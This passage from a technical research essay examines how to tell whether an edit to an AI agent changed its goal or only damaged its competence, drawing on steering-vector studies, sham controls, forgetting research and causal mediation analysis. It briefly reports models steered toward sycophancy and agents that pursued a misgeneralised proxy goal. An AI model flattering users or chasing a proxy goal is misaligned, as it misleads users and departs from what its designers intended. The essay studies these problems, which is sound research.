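Every benchmark must therefore pass, and a noisy result counts against the edit. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. For each budget, he chose the strength that had the greatest effect on behaviour while staying within it. If no edit qualified, he set the strength to zero. He then froze every setting and tested it on new questions. A setting *survived* if its effect on behaviour was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks stayed within budget.

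| Budget | Nonzero settings, out of 56 | Behaviour held up | Capabilities held up | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects carried over to new questions. Across the 109 distinct settings, the probability of the target answer changed by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones. With a capability budget of 1 point, nearly every setting kept its effect on behaviour, but fewer than half stayed within the budget.

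These results don't show that most of those settings did real damage, because the strict budget is sensitive to sampling error, as Raj acknowledges. As a rough example, if steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, the true change in accuracy is zero. But the margin of error is about 1 point, so the edit has only about an even chance of passing on that benchmark, and it has to pass on all three. Selection adds to the problem because some strengths passed the first round by luck. The two-door designers would have the same difficulty with sampling error. If the original and edited agents both succeed in 92% of neutral levels, each would need to play about 630 levels for an even chance of passing a 3-point budget, and about 5,700 for a 1-point budget. Running both agents on the same levels would reduce these numbers if they tend to fail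 on the same ones.

Raj next tested the 3-point settings on abilities he hadn't protected. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the 3-point budget. He used only 64 problems, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose by an average of 6.63%. Predictions tended to get worse as he steered more strongly relative to the size of a model's normal activations.

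Raj also tested free-form writing, and had a language model score answers to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. Sycophancy rose and fell as intended, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. In 12 of 288 comparisons, all from Llama 3.1, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens, which a multiple-choice test could not have shown.

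Raj also steered with random vectors and with vectors from shuffled examples. These had almost no effect on the target behaviours, so the real vectors worked because of their direction, not just their size. But he compared them only on behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether a random vector of the same size would have damaged capabilities as much.

### Which abilities should the budget protect?

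No single benchmark seems to give early warning of capability loss for every edit. Among Raj's models, the benchmark that limited the edit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and frequently HellaSwag for the other three. Herbster and colleagues found MMLU the most sensitive of their three benchmarks; the other two tested multi-turn conversation and compared answers with the unsteered model's. In Raj's experiment, however, the edited model passed on MMLU while its maths performance fell.

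*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also compares steering settings by their benefits and their capability losses, but it adds up the changes on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Gains on some benchmarks can therefore hide losses on others. An edit that raised three scores by 2 points each and lowered the fourth by 6 would show no total loss. This could happen in practice, since some settings in that study slightly improved some scores. Raj's rule of judging an edit by its worst benchmark is safer for detecting damage.

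It may be possible to predict which abilities an edit will affect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tried to predict this from the similarity between a model's internal representations of different behaviours. The similarities helped predict the direction and relative order of side effects, but knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering was better for identifying the largest effects. Raj found much the same in 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another. Similarity between the two behaviours' vectors was weakly related to the direction of the effect (a correlation of 0.29) but hardly at all to its size (0.04). Designers could use such forecasts to add tests, but a small predicted effect is a poor reason to leave a test out.

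### Measuring capability during the test itself

Researchers can record signs of capability in the same episodes in which they measure the agent's choices, instead of setting separate tasks. Such a measure is called a *capability covariate*. If the choices change but the covariates don't, a general loss of capability is a less likely explanation.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used this approach on two families of language models. In each family, he compared the publisher's model with a version whose weights had been edited to remove a particular behaviour. His task never triggered that behaviour. Both versions had to predict from the same information whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming week. He collected 21,600 decisions on 60 stocks over 18 weeks.

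The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in the first family and 7.4 in the second. Measures of instruction-following changed little. Every answer from every model was in the required format, and nearly all listed the required number of risks. The models also had to name an event that would change their minds. The share of answers that gave a specific price or level for that event fell from 95% to 85% in the first family and stayed at 100% in the second. Since the second family's predictions shifted without any measured loss in instruction-following, such a loss can't be the general explanation.

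The covariates are narrow, though. They show that the edited models could still follow instructions, but not that they could still weigh evidence. Most were also at or near 100% before the edit, so they could have missed a moderate loss of skill. The predictions couldn't reveal such a loss, because every model performed at about chance. In the two-door levels, better covariates would be how many times the agent walks into a wall and how direct its path is to whichever door it reaches. An agent with intact skills should score well on both, even when it chooses the wrong door.

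### When a neutral task isn't neutral

One objection to all these tests is that an edit may reduce the agent's effort. It might weaken the old goal without fully installing the new one, leaving an agent that doesn't much care about either door. Such an agent would do badly on neutral levels even though it could navigate them. The two-sided definition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the two goals, and an indifferent agent has neither.

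For this reason, success on a neutral level is better evidence than failure. An agent that gets through a hard maze far more often than chance must have the skill, but one that doesn't may lack either skill or motivation. One way to tell is to vary the route and the objects separately. If the agent lacks skill, failures should depend mainly on the route and become more common when it includes a detour, whereas if it lacks motivation, they should depend on what is at the end of the route. The designers could also look for anything the agent still does well in the same mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their proxy return. Walking efficiently to patches of blue wall, for example, would show that the agent can still move through the maze.

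Another objection is that the neutral tasks may leave out the skill that matters. Twin levels reduce this risk because they come from the test levels, but they don't test whether the agent can tell red from blue, since both doors are in the same place. If an edit damaged the agent's perception of colour, the agent would still pass every twin, and then choose more or less at random when the doors were apart. The designers would conclude that its goal had changed. Edit B could have produced an agent that wants the blue door but often mistakes the red one for it.

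To test for this, the designers need a task in which colour matters equally under both goals. If the training levels had contained pits that differed from harmless puddles only in colour, an agent would need colour vision to avoid them whichever door was its goal. Without such a task, success on neutral levels shows only that the shared skills are intact. It doesn't show that the agent can still recognise the target, which is the ability an edit aimed at the target seems most likely to disturb.

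### Recovery after brief training

If an edited agent does badly on neutral tasks, a short period of further training on them can help show why. A quick recovery suggests that the skill was still in the network and the edit had disrupted the agent's access to it, but the agent may also have learned the skill again during the training.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem for facts in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a language model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They took copies of the model from different points in this process, trained each one briefly on questions about half of the original people, and tested it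 on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final copy. Nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so the model must have retained the answers.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where old facts came back without any training on old facts at all. In some of their experiments, recall of one set of facts collapsed when they began training a model on new ones, then partly recovered as the same training continued, and later declined slowly. They explain this with a small model in which each fact has a key

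*k*ᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) *e*ᵢ,

where μ is a direction shared by all the facts, *e*ᵢ is specific to one fact, and α (which has nothing to do with edit strength here) is the amount of sharing. Early in training, the new facts push the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model's answers shift towards those of the new facts. Even at the lowest point, most of the old facts in the small model still ranked their correct answer first among the answers from their own half of the vocabulary. Removing the shared part of the change restored recall almost entirely. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, which no single correction can undo.

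A steering vector also moves every activation in the same direction, so it could hide a skill in a similar way, but the designers can switch it off. Recovery tests are therefore more useful for weight edits, particularly if nobody kept the original weights. A check based on Palit and colleagues' ranking test requires no training. When the edited agent makes a wrong move, the designers can check whether the correct move is still its second choice more often than chance would predict.

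Navigation is harder to test by retraining than factual recall, because practice in some mazes helps in others. Retraining the agent on half the neutral levels and testing it on the rest therefore wouldn't prove that it had retained the skill. The speed of recovery is better evidence. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) estimates that one to three passes through 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse disrupted access in language models, while real forgetting requires extensive retraining. Those figures won't transfer directly to a maze agent, so the designers need their own comparison. They could give equal practice to the edited agent, an untrained network, and a partly trained agent that starts with the same neutral score as the edited one. If the edited agent improves much faster than the other two, it is probably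 recovering a skill it already had.

The practice levels must be neutral in both directions, or the training will also teach the agent which door to prefer. Even neutral practice could strengthen a general habit of going to doors, so the designers should measure the agent's choices before and after practice. They should also keep the original neutral score, since it measures the agent's competence with the edit alone. If a little practice brings that score back up, the edit may still be worth using.

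## How can the two agents be compared at equal competence?

Edit A's agent succeeds on 70% of the neutral levels and the retrained agent on 92%, so lost skill probably explains some of Edit A's 32-point shortfall at the blue door. To find out how much, the designers can bring both agents to the same neutral score and run the blue-door levels again. Any difference that is left, called the *remaining divergence*, might be explained by a change of goal.

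They can make the retrained agent worse, make the edited agent better, or turn the edit down. Each method relies on an assumption.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Use an earlier copy of the retrained agent | It already had the new goal when its skill was lower |
| Add random moves to the retrained agent | Random slips do the same harm as the edit |
| Apply a sham edit to the retrained agent | The sham harms the same skills and leaves the goal alone |
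| Give the edited agent practice on neutral levels | Practice restores skill and leaves the goal alone |
| Lower the edit strength | The new goal survives at the lower strength |

### Weakening the retrained agent

Training programs usually save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The designers can look for one that scores about 70% on the neutral levels, which takes almost no extra work. An agent trained from scratch might well have a suitable checkpoint, if it learned early that blue doors give reward and spent the rest of its training getting better at reaching them. A fine-tuned agent learns in the opposite order, because it starts as the original agent, which already navigates well. Its early checkpoints therefore combine good navigation with the old goal.

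Adding random moves is just as easy. With some probability at each step, the program replaces the agent's move with a random one, and the designers raise that probability until the neutral score falls to 70%. But this noise doesn't imitate a lost skill well, because an agent knocked off its path can see where it is and carry on from there. If a fifth of its moves were random, it would complete a 20-step walk without a wrong move only about 4% of the time, yet in an open grid it would nearly always arrive well within a limit of 100 steps. To lower its success rate by 22 points, the designers might need so much noise that the agent wandered about and reached the red door by accident. An agent that has lost the ability to go round walls would instead get stuck at the same wall however much time it had.

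Noise can also lower performance on the wrong kind of level. Suppose Edit A installed the new goal perfectly but damaged the agent's ability to take detours, so that it succeeds on 92% of open neutral levels and 48% of those with a detour. Adding enough noise to give the retrained agent the same average might leave it at 78% and 62%. If half of the neutral levels but 80% of the blue-door levels need detours, the edited agent would be expected to succeed on 57% of the blue-door levels and the noisy retrained agent on 65%. The designers would attribute the remaining 8-point divergence to the goal, although all of it came from lost skill. They could prevent this error by using neutral levels with the same walls as the test levels, or by matching the agents separately on each kind of level.

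A *sham edit* disturbs the network about as much as the real edit but carries no information about the new goal. If the real edit is a steering vector, the designers could instead add a different vector at the same layer, at whatever strength lowers the neutral score to 70%. Since the sham edit acts on the same activations at every step, the mistakes it causes are more likely than random slips to resemble Edit A's.

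Suppose the designers weaken the retrained agent in this way, using several sham vectors and averaging the results. When it scores 70% on the neutral levels, it reaches the blue door in 66% of episodes, the red door in 8% and neither in 26%. A loss of skill as large as Edit A's therefore lowers the blue-door rate of an agent with the right goal by 24 points, which leaves 8 of Edit A's 32 points unexplained. Edit B needs almost no matching, because it already scores 91% on the neutral levels. A retrained agent weakened to that score reaches the blue door in 89% of episodes, so 31 of Edit B's 32 points remain unexplained.

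With 100 episodes per agent, Edit A's remaining 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. The designers would need about 280 episodes per agent to distinguish a difference of that size from zero, and more to allow for errors in the matching. Edit B's 31-point difference is clearly distinguishable from zero even with 100 episodes per agent.

### Restoring the edited agent or turning the edit down

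The designers can also train Edit A's agent further on neutral levels until it scores 92%. If it then reaches the blue door in 84% of episodes, the remaining divergence is 6 points, compared with 8 when they weakened the retrained agent.

If the network practises with a steering vector switched on, it might recover its skill by learning to cancel the vector, a further risk besides the general one that practice will teach a preference. Cancelling the vector would bring the old goal back, and the network would lose no reward for this on neutral levels, because the old goal earns as much there as the new one. The designers should therefore measure how often the agent visits the red door before and after practice. If Edit A's rate rose from 12% to 40%, the practice would have undone the edit and made the comparison worthless.

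Turning the edit down has a precedent in machine unlearning. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare gentler methods, which erased less of the target data, with methods that erased it well but damaged the language model. They measured memory by *extraction strength*, which is 1 minus the smallest fraction of a text that the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. Extraction strength should be low on the data the model is meant to forget and high on all other data.

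They then mixed the weights from before and after unlearning,

(1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after,

and chose the largest α that kept at least a set share of the original extraction strength on the other data. After that, they could compare the methods on the forgotten data alone.

Before calibration, gradient ascent had reduced extraction strength to nearly zero on both kinds of data. In one test, where a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 5% of its data, the calibrated version scored 0.70 on the data to be forgotten, against 0.77 before any unlearning. Gradient ascent could therefore erase very little without badly damaging the model. A variant with an added penalty for changing the model's other answers scored 0.10. The matching was only approximate, as scores on retained data ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 across methods, but that can't account for such a large difference.

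*GRU* (2025) uses the same calibration at three levels, keeping 85%, 90% or 95% of the model's performance on the retained data, and finds that its own method has the same advantage at each level. Testing several levels is sensible because the ranking of two edits could depend on how much performance loss the designers allow.

Wang and colleagues preferred mixing to retuning each method because mixing had smooth effects, while small changes in training settings often had erratic ones. A steering vector already has an adjustable strength, so the designers could do much the same with Edit A. But suppose Edit A at half strength scored 90% on the neutral levels and went to the red door in 40% of episodes. Halving the strength would have removed most of the damage, but also much of the new goal. Lowering the strength is a good way to compare several edits under the same limit on capability loss.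 It can't show how much of the 32-point gap at full strength came from lost skill, because it changes the goal and the skill together.

### What makes a good sham edit?

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) has the most careful sham-edit design so far. It tests whether a steering vector works because of the concept it is supposed to represent, or whether any comparable disturbance would have a similar effect. Its main test used contrastive activation addition to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and compared the resulting vector with 960 shams.

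The shams had to disturb the model as much as the real vector did. Luo and colleagues measured disturbance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* over the same options:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*).

The KL divergence between two sets of action probabilities is zero if the sets are identical. Suppose an unedited agent goes straight on with probability 0.9 and turns with probability 0.1, and an edit changes these to 0.72 and 0.28. The KL divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.72) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.28), or about 0.10.

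The *off-target KL*, κ, averages this quantity over prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. It compares the unedited model's predictions with the edited model's over the next 16 tokens. For every vector, real or sham, Luo and colleagues searched for a strength that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only these neutral prompts in the search, so they couldn't tune the strength to get a favourable result on sycophancy.

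Researchers more often match vectors by length, but vectors of equal length can cause very different amounts of disturbance. For a small edit that adds a vector *v* at strength *c*,

κ ≈ ½ *c*² *v*ᵀ*Fv*,

where *F*, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small push in each direction. Beating a long vector proves nothing if later layers ignore its direction. A direction with a quarter of the sensitivity needs twice the strength to produce the same κ. Once κ is equal, any difference between the vectors' effects on the target behaviour comes from where they point.

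For the two-door agent, the designers could calculate off-target KL from its move probabilities on neutral levels. But this KL measures how much the edit disturbs the agent's behavior, not how competent the agent is. An edit that makes the agent switch between two equally short routes raises the KL without hurting its performance, while one altered move beside a pit can end the episode. When the designers use a sham to weaken the retrained agent, they still need to match the two agents' scores on neutral levels.

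Luo and colleagues drew 320 shams from each of three families. *Isotropic* shams point in random directions. *PCA-subspace* shams are random combinations of the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most. *Sign-randomised* shams come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but the order of subtraction within each pair is random. This is meant to remove the concept while keeping everything else about how the vector was built.

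The real vector shifted the model's preference towards the intended answers by an average of 4.23 on a log-odds scale. The table compares it with the shams. The *p*-values are adjusted for the three comparisons, and the threshold for passing was *p* < 0.01.

| Sham family | 95th percentile of effects | Shams that beat the real vector | *p*-value | Shams with cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
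| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The vector passed the first test against two families of shams and narrowly failed against the third. The second test required it to beat the shams on the questions where it worked worst, and it failed against all three families. On seven of the 128 questions, it moved the model at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive the second test is, so they treat the result as a failure to show that the effect is specific, not as evidence that it isn't.

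Some vectors did pass the full procedure. One that made the model continue English text in French passed in both models tested, and one meant to reduce toxic language passed in one of the two. None of these passes held when the assumptions behind the randomisation were relaxed slightly.

The narrow failure is hard to interpret because many of the sign-randomised shams still resembled the real vector. All four shams that beat the real vector had a cosine similarity to it above 0.80. The shams resemble it because the differences between paired examples tend to share a direction. If they all pointed exactly the same way, the coin tosses could only shorten the average or reverse it, and setting the strength by κ would make up for the shortening. Using more pairs doesn't solve this, because the typical size of a sham's cosine similarity depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies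 along the average direction. For this vector, that proportion predicted a standard deviation of 0.61 for the cosine similarity, and the measured value was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

Even shams with a cosine of only around 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on average, compared with 26% for completely random ones. If the designers weakened the retrained agent with a sham that pointed partly *against* Edit A's vector, the sham might push the agent back towards the red door. They would then count the missed blue doors as lost skill and underestimate the remaining divergence. Using shams nearly perpendicular to the real vector and reporting the cosines would be safer, but such shams are more likely to damage skills other than those the real edit damages.

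Another kind of control is deliberately made for the wrong goal. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares each vector with one made by the same recipe for a competing target. To count as useful, a vector must also beat random vectors and do little harm to factual accuracy and coherence. The two-door designers could use their recipe to make a vector for a green door. If that vector sent the agent to the blue door as often as the blue-door vector did, the blue-door edit would probably only be weakening the old goal.

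Shams also can't show exactly what a vector has installed. Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors on facts that the user sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, using two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, so it seems to have made the models disagree with the user rather than answer more truthfully.

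### Why the two directions of matching disagree

Weakening the retrained agent left 8 points of Edit A's gap, and restoring the edited agent left 6. These are the four success rates at the blue door, in percent:

| | Retrained agent's skill | Edit A's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent's goal | 90 | 66 |
| Edit A's goal | 84 | 58 |

Losing skill costs 24 points if the agent has the retrained agent's goal and 26 if it has Edit A's. A trace of the old goal might matter only when the agent is close to the red door, for instance, and a clumsy agent would stray there more often. (With 100 episodes per agent, the 2-point disagreement could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 16 points.)

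Epidemiologists and social scientists have the same problem when they study how a treatment works. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a cause of clots, so its total effect mixes a harmful direct effect with a protective indirect one. Pregnancy is a *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome. In the two-door comparison, the treatment is using the edited agent instead of the retrained one, the mediator is competence, and the outcome is reaching the blue door.

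Pearl defines the *natural direct effect* as the change in outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator stays at the value it would have had without treatment. For Edit A, that is 84 − 90 = −6. The *natural indirect effect* keeps the treatment as it was and gives the mediator the value it would have had with treatment, which is 66 − 90 = −24. The two add up to −30, although the total effect is −32. Pearl proved that the correct formula is

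total effect = indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change.

If Edit A's skill is kept fixed, switching from Edit A's goal to the retrained agent's adds 66 − 58 = 8 points, and −24 − 8 = −32. The simple sum is right in linear models, where reversing a change always reverses its effect exactly.

Both directions of matching therefore give correct answers to slightly different questions. In the terminology of Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues' *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021), the −6 is a *pure* direct effect, because the mediator stays at its untreated level, and the −8 is a *total* direct effect, because it is at its treated level. Most of the 174 epidemiological studies they reviewed didn't test for an interaction between treatment and mediator, so few researchers seem to check whether the two effects differ.

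The disagreement can be much larger than 2 points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then works with it against the disease. The drug and the protein are each useless without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the treatment works. Similarly, an edit could leave an agent with a pull towards the red door that acts only at close range and a clumsiness that adds only a few extra steps. Either fault alone might leave success at 90%, while both together lowered it to 58%. We would then attribute all 32 points to the goal if we weakened the retrained agent, but to competence if we restored the edited agent.

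*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) describes how to split a total effect into four parts. One is zero here if we count the retrained agent as undamaged. The others are the effect of lost skill alone (24 points), the effect of the changed goal alone (6) and the effect that requires both (2). The designers need to match in both directions to get these numbers, but if they report them separately, they don't have to assign the last 2 points to either fault.

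### The risk of matching on something the edit changed

Leaving both agents as they are and comparing them only on levels they can navigate, or adjusting statistically for their neutral scores, can bias the comparison. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that selecting or adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the result in any direction and by any amount.

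They demonstrated this with 1,182 participants who read a short biography of an American state judge. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. When they controlled for how politically distant each participant felt from the judge, the estimate shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Among participants who felt politically close to her, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26.

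The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without having read about it. Comparing the two groups undid the randomisation. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals.

The two-door designers would make the same mistake if they kept only the test levels whose neutral versions each agent had passed. Suppose half the levels need a detour, and Edit A's agent again passes 92% of the open neutral levels and 48% of the others. Suppose it also aims at the blue door in 95% of the open test levels but only 70% of those with detours, perhaps because the red door is often nearer in those. Across all test levels, it aims at the blue door 82.5% of the time. About two thirds of the levels kept for this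 agent are open, so it aims at the blue door in about 86% of them, and the selection hides about a fifth of the goal error.

Weakening and restoring avoid this trap because the designers change competence directly instead of selecting for it. Montgomery and colleagues mention similar experiments on people but warn that they are very difficult, because they need a second treatment that changes the mediator and affects the outcome only through it. A sham edit and neutral practice are attempts at such a treatment.

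Pearl points out that measuring natural effects would generally mean testing the same individuals both with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible with people. It is easier with agents, because the designers can copy an agent and replay a level from the same starting square as often as they like. They can therefore check whether a sham causes the same failures as the real edit. If Edit A and the weakened retrained agent each fail 30 of 100 neutral levels, they would both fail about 9 of the same levels if their failures were unrelated. An overlap of 25 would suggest that the sham had damaged much the same skills, while an overlap of 10 would mean that the two agents were equal only on average.

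The results still depend on the four assumptions that Rijnhart and colleagues list for natural effects. Two of these are that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, or both the treatment and the mediator. The designers can largely ensure this by making the edited and the retrained agent from the same original and giving the retrained agent no more practice than a control copy gets. A third is that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Level difficulty influences both, which is another reason to match the agents on each kind of level.

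The fourth assumption, which is the hardest to satisfy, is that the treatment changes nothing that influences both the mediator and the outcome. An edit that made the agent less interested in doors of any colour would violate it, because the agent would do worse on neutral levels and at the blue door without having lost any skill. Matching would then wrongly count part of the goal change as damage.

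The designers can avoid this assumption by making a more modest claim. A *controlled direct effect* compares the two treatments with the mediator fixed at a level the researcher chooses. Rijnhart and colleagues note that it needs only two of the four assumptions, the one about the treatment and the outcome and the one about the mediator and the outcome. In this example, the claim would be that the agent with Edit A reaches the blue door 8 points less often than the retrained agent when both have the skill that a neutral score of 70% represents. This comparison doesn't show how much of the original gap the loss of skill caused.

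Nearly equal neutral scores don't establish equal competence either. Montgomery and colleagues warn that finding no significant difference in the mediator doesn't rule out bias, because the treatment may have raised the mediator in some cases and lowered it in others. Edit B's neutral score of 91% could reflect one lost skill and one improved skill. But hidden damage could explain its remaining 31 points only if it sent the agent to the wrong door in about a third of episodes while barely changing its neutral score. Impaired colour vision could do that, unlike clumsiness. Edit A's remaining 6 to 8 points are much easier to explain, because a sham that damaged slightly different skills could produce a difference of that size even if Edit A had installed the new goal perfectly.

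## What do the remaining errors reveal about the objective?

After matching for competence, 8 points of Edit A's shortfall at the blue door and 31 of Edit B's remain unexplained. Neither remainder proves a different goal yet, because hidden damage could still be the cause. So far the designers have only counted how often each agent misses the blue door, but where it goes instead is further evidence. An agent seeking something else should repeatedly end up at that thing, while a clumsy agent's failed episodes should end in many different places.

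### Where the missing episodes go

The table compares each edited agent with a retrained agent that the designers weakened to the same neutral score. The numbers are again invented, and are percentages of episodes.

| Agent | Blue door | Red door | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, weakened to 70% on neutral levels | 66 | 8 | 26 |
| Edit A | 58 | 12 | 30 |
| Retrained, weakened to 91% on neutral levels | 89 | 4 | 7 |
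| Edit B | 58 | 36 | 6 |

Edit A's agent loses 4 of its 8 points to the red door and the other 4 to neither door. About 29% of its failures end at the red door, compared with 24% for the weakened retrained agent, so it fails in much the same way, only more often. We would expect this if the sham edits had done slightly less damage than the real one. The 4-point increase in red-door visits has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it may be chance. Edit B's agent goes to the red door 32 points more often than its weakened counterpart and gets lost no more often, which capability loss alone wouldn't explain.

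Some visits to the red door are accidents, and the designers can estimate how many. In the platform game where agents had learned to run to the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would pick up a coin it couldn't see. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end picked up a relocated coin more often than this baseline, so they were probably still slightly drawn to it. For the two-door agents, the designers could draw the red door as ordinary floor and count how often the agent steps on that square. If Edit A's agent did so in 10% of episodes, nearly all of its 12% rate of red-door visits would be accidental.

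A third goal would show up among the episodes that end at neither door. Suppose that 20 of Edit A's 30 such episodes ended beside a patch of blue wall, compared with 5 of the weakened retrained agent's 26. The designers would suspect that the edit had made the agent seek anything blue. Repeated errors are evidence of a goal only if the agent adjusts its route to keep making them, so the designers could check by moving the patches. An agent that seeks the patches should follow them to their new positions, walking round an obstacle to get there, while an agent that is merely stuck will stay in the same corner.

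The same approach can separate two goals that usually coincide. Running to the right and running to the end wall look identical in the platform game, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, and someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

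### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also gave an early demonstration that a formal test can separate the two kinds of failure. Their test compares how probable a path is under a goal-seeking policy, which they call an *agent*, and under an unoptimised one, which they call a *device*.

They worked in a 20 × 20 grid. The goal-seeking policy could be heading for any open square, with every square equally likely beforehand. It moved towards that square except for some share of random moves, and they averaged over all possible shares. The device was a fixed rule that chose a move according to what was directly in front of it, such as a wall or empty floor, with the same allowance for random moves. They then scripted four kinds of path:

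- The shortest path to the usual goal square.
- The shortest path to that same square after the goal had moved elsewhere.
- A path from an unfamiliar starting square that moved at random for 50 steps, unless it happened to cross a memorised route, which it then followed to the goal.
- The shortest path to a goal that had moved.

| Path | −log probability, agent | −log probability, device | Probability that it is an agent |
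|---|---|---|---|
| Usual task | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Success with a moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. The path to the wrong goal looks as goal-directed as the two successful paths, but the odds are about 14 to 1 against an agent having produced the path that ends in capability failure.

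This was an easy test, because Langosco and colleagues had written the paths themselves and made the incapable policy move mostly at random. A damaged network may fail in a much more regular pattern. If it always walked into one corner and stopped, the test would probably classify it as an agent whose goal was that corner, since every open square is a possible goal. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a sensible set of goals is hard and that the calculation becomes intractable in larger environments. In a small grid, though, the designers could apply the test to Edit A's 30 failed paths and see whether "heading for a blue patch" explains them better than a mindless rule does.

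### A noisy agent with two goals

The designers may prefer to estimate goal and competence together, which they can do with a model of how both affect the agent's moves. A common choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes. For the two doors, it gives the probability of move *a* in state *s* as

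P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β *Q*_w(*s*, *a*)).

Here *w* is the weight the agent puts on the new goal, so reaching the blue door is worth *w* to it and reaching the red door is worth 1 − *w*. *Q*_w(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent could expect under these values if it made move *a* in state *s* and then acted as well as possible. β measures competence. At β = 0 every move is equally likely, and as β rises the agent chooses the best move more reliably.

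Suppose two agents each face two choices. The first is at a fork, between the blue door and the red door, which are equally far away. The second is between a corridor that leads to both doors and a pit worth nothing. In the simplest version of the model, the log-odds of choosing blue at the fork are β(2*w* − 1), and the log-odds of choosing the corridor over the pit are β.

| | β | *w* | Chooses blue at the fork | Avoids the pit |
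|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 69% | 98% |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 69% | 73% |

The agents choose the blue door equally often, but for different reasons: Agent 1 only slightly prefers blue, while Agent 2 strongly prefers it but often makes mistakes in acting on that preference. We can tell them apart by how they behave on the neutral choice.

The calculation works only because the two door values add up to 1. Without that rule, we could multiply both values by 10 and divide β by 10 and get the same behaviour. We could also make a difference in competence look like a difference in how much the agents care, by setting β = 1 for both and saying that Agent 1 values the doors at 2.4 and 1.6 while Agent 2 values them at 0.9 and 0.1.

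Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, analysed this problem for players in competitive games. Their behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature (the inverse of β), so a careful player in a game with low stakes looks the same as a careless one in a game with high stakes. Virk and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the norm of the reward-weight vector at 1. If the true norm is different, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are still right. They confirmed this in simulated games by assuming norms from a tenth to ten times the true one.

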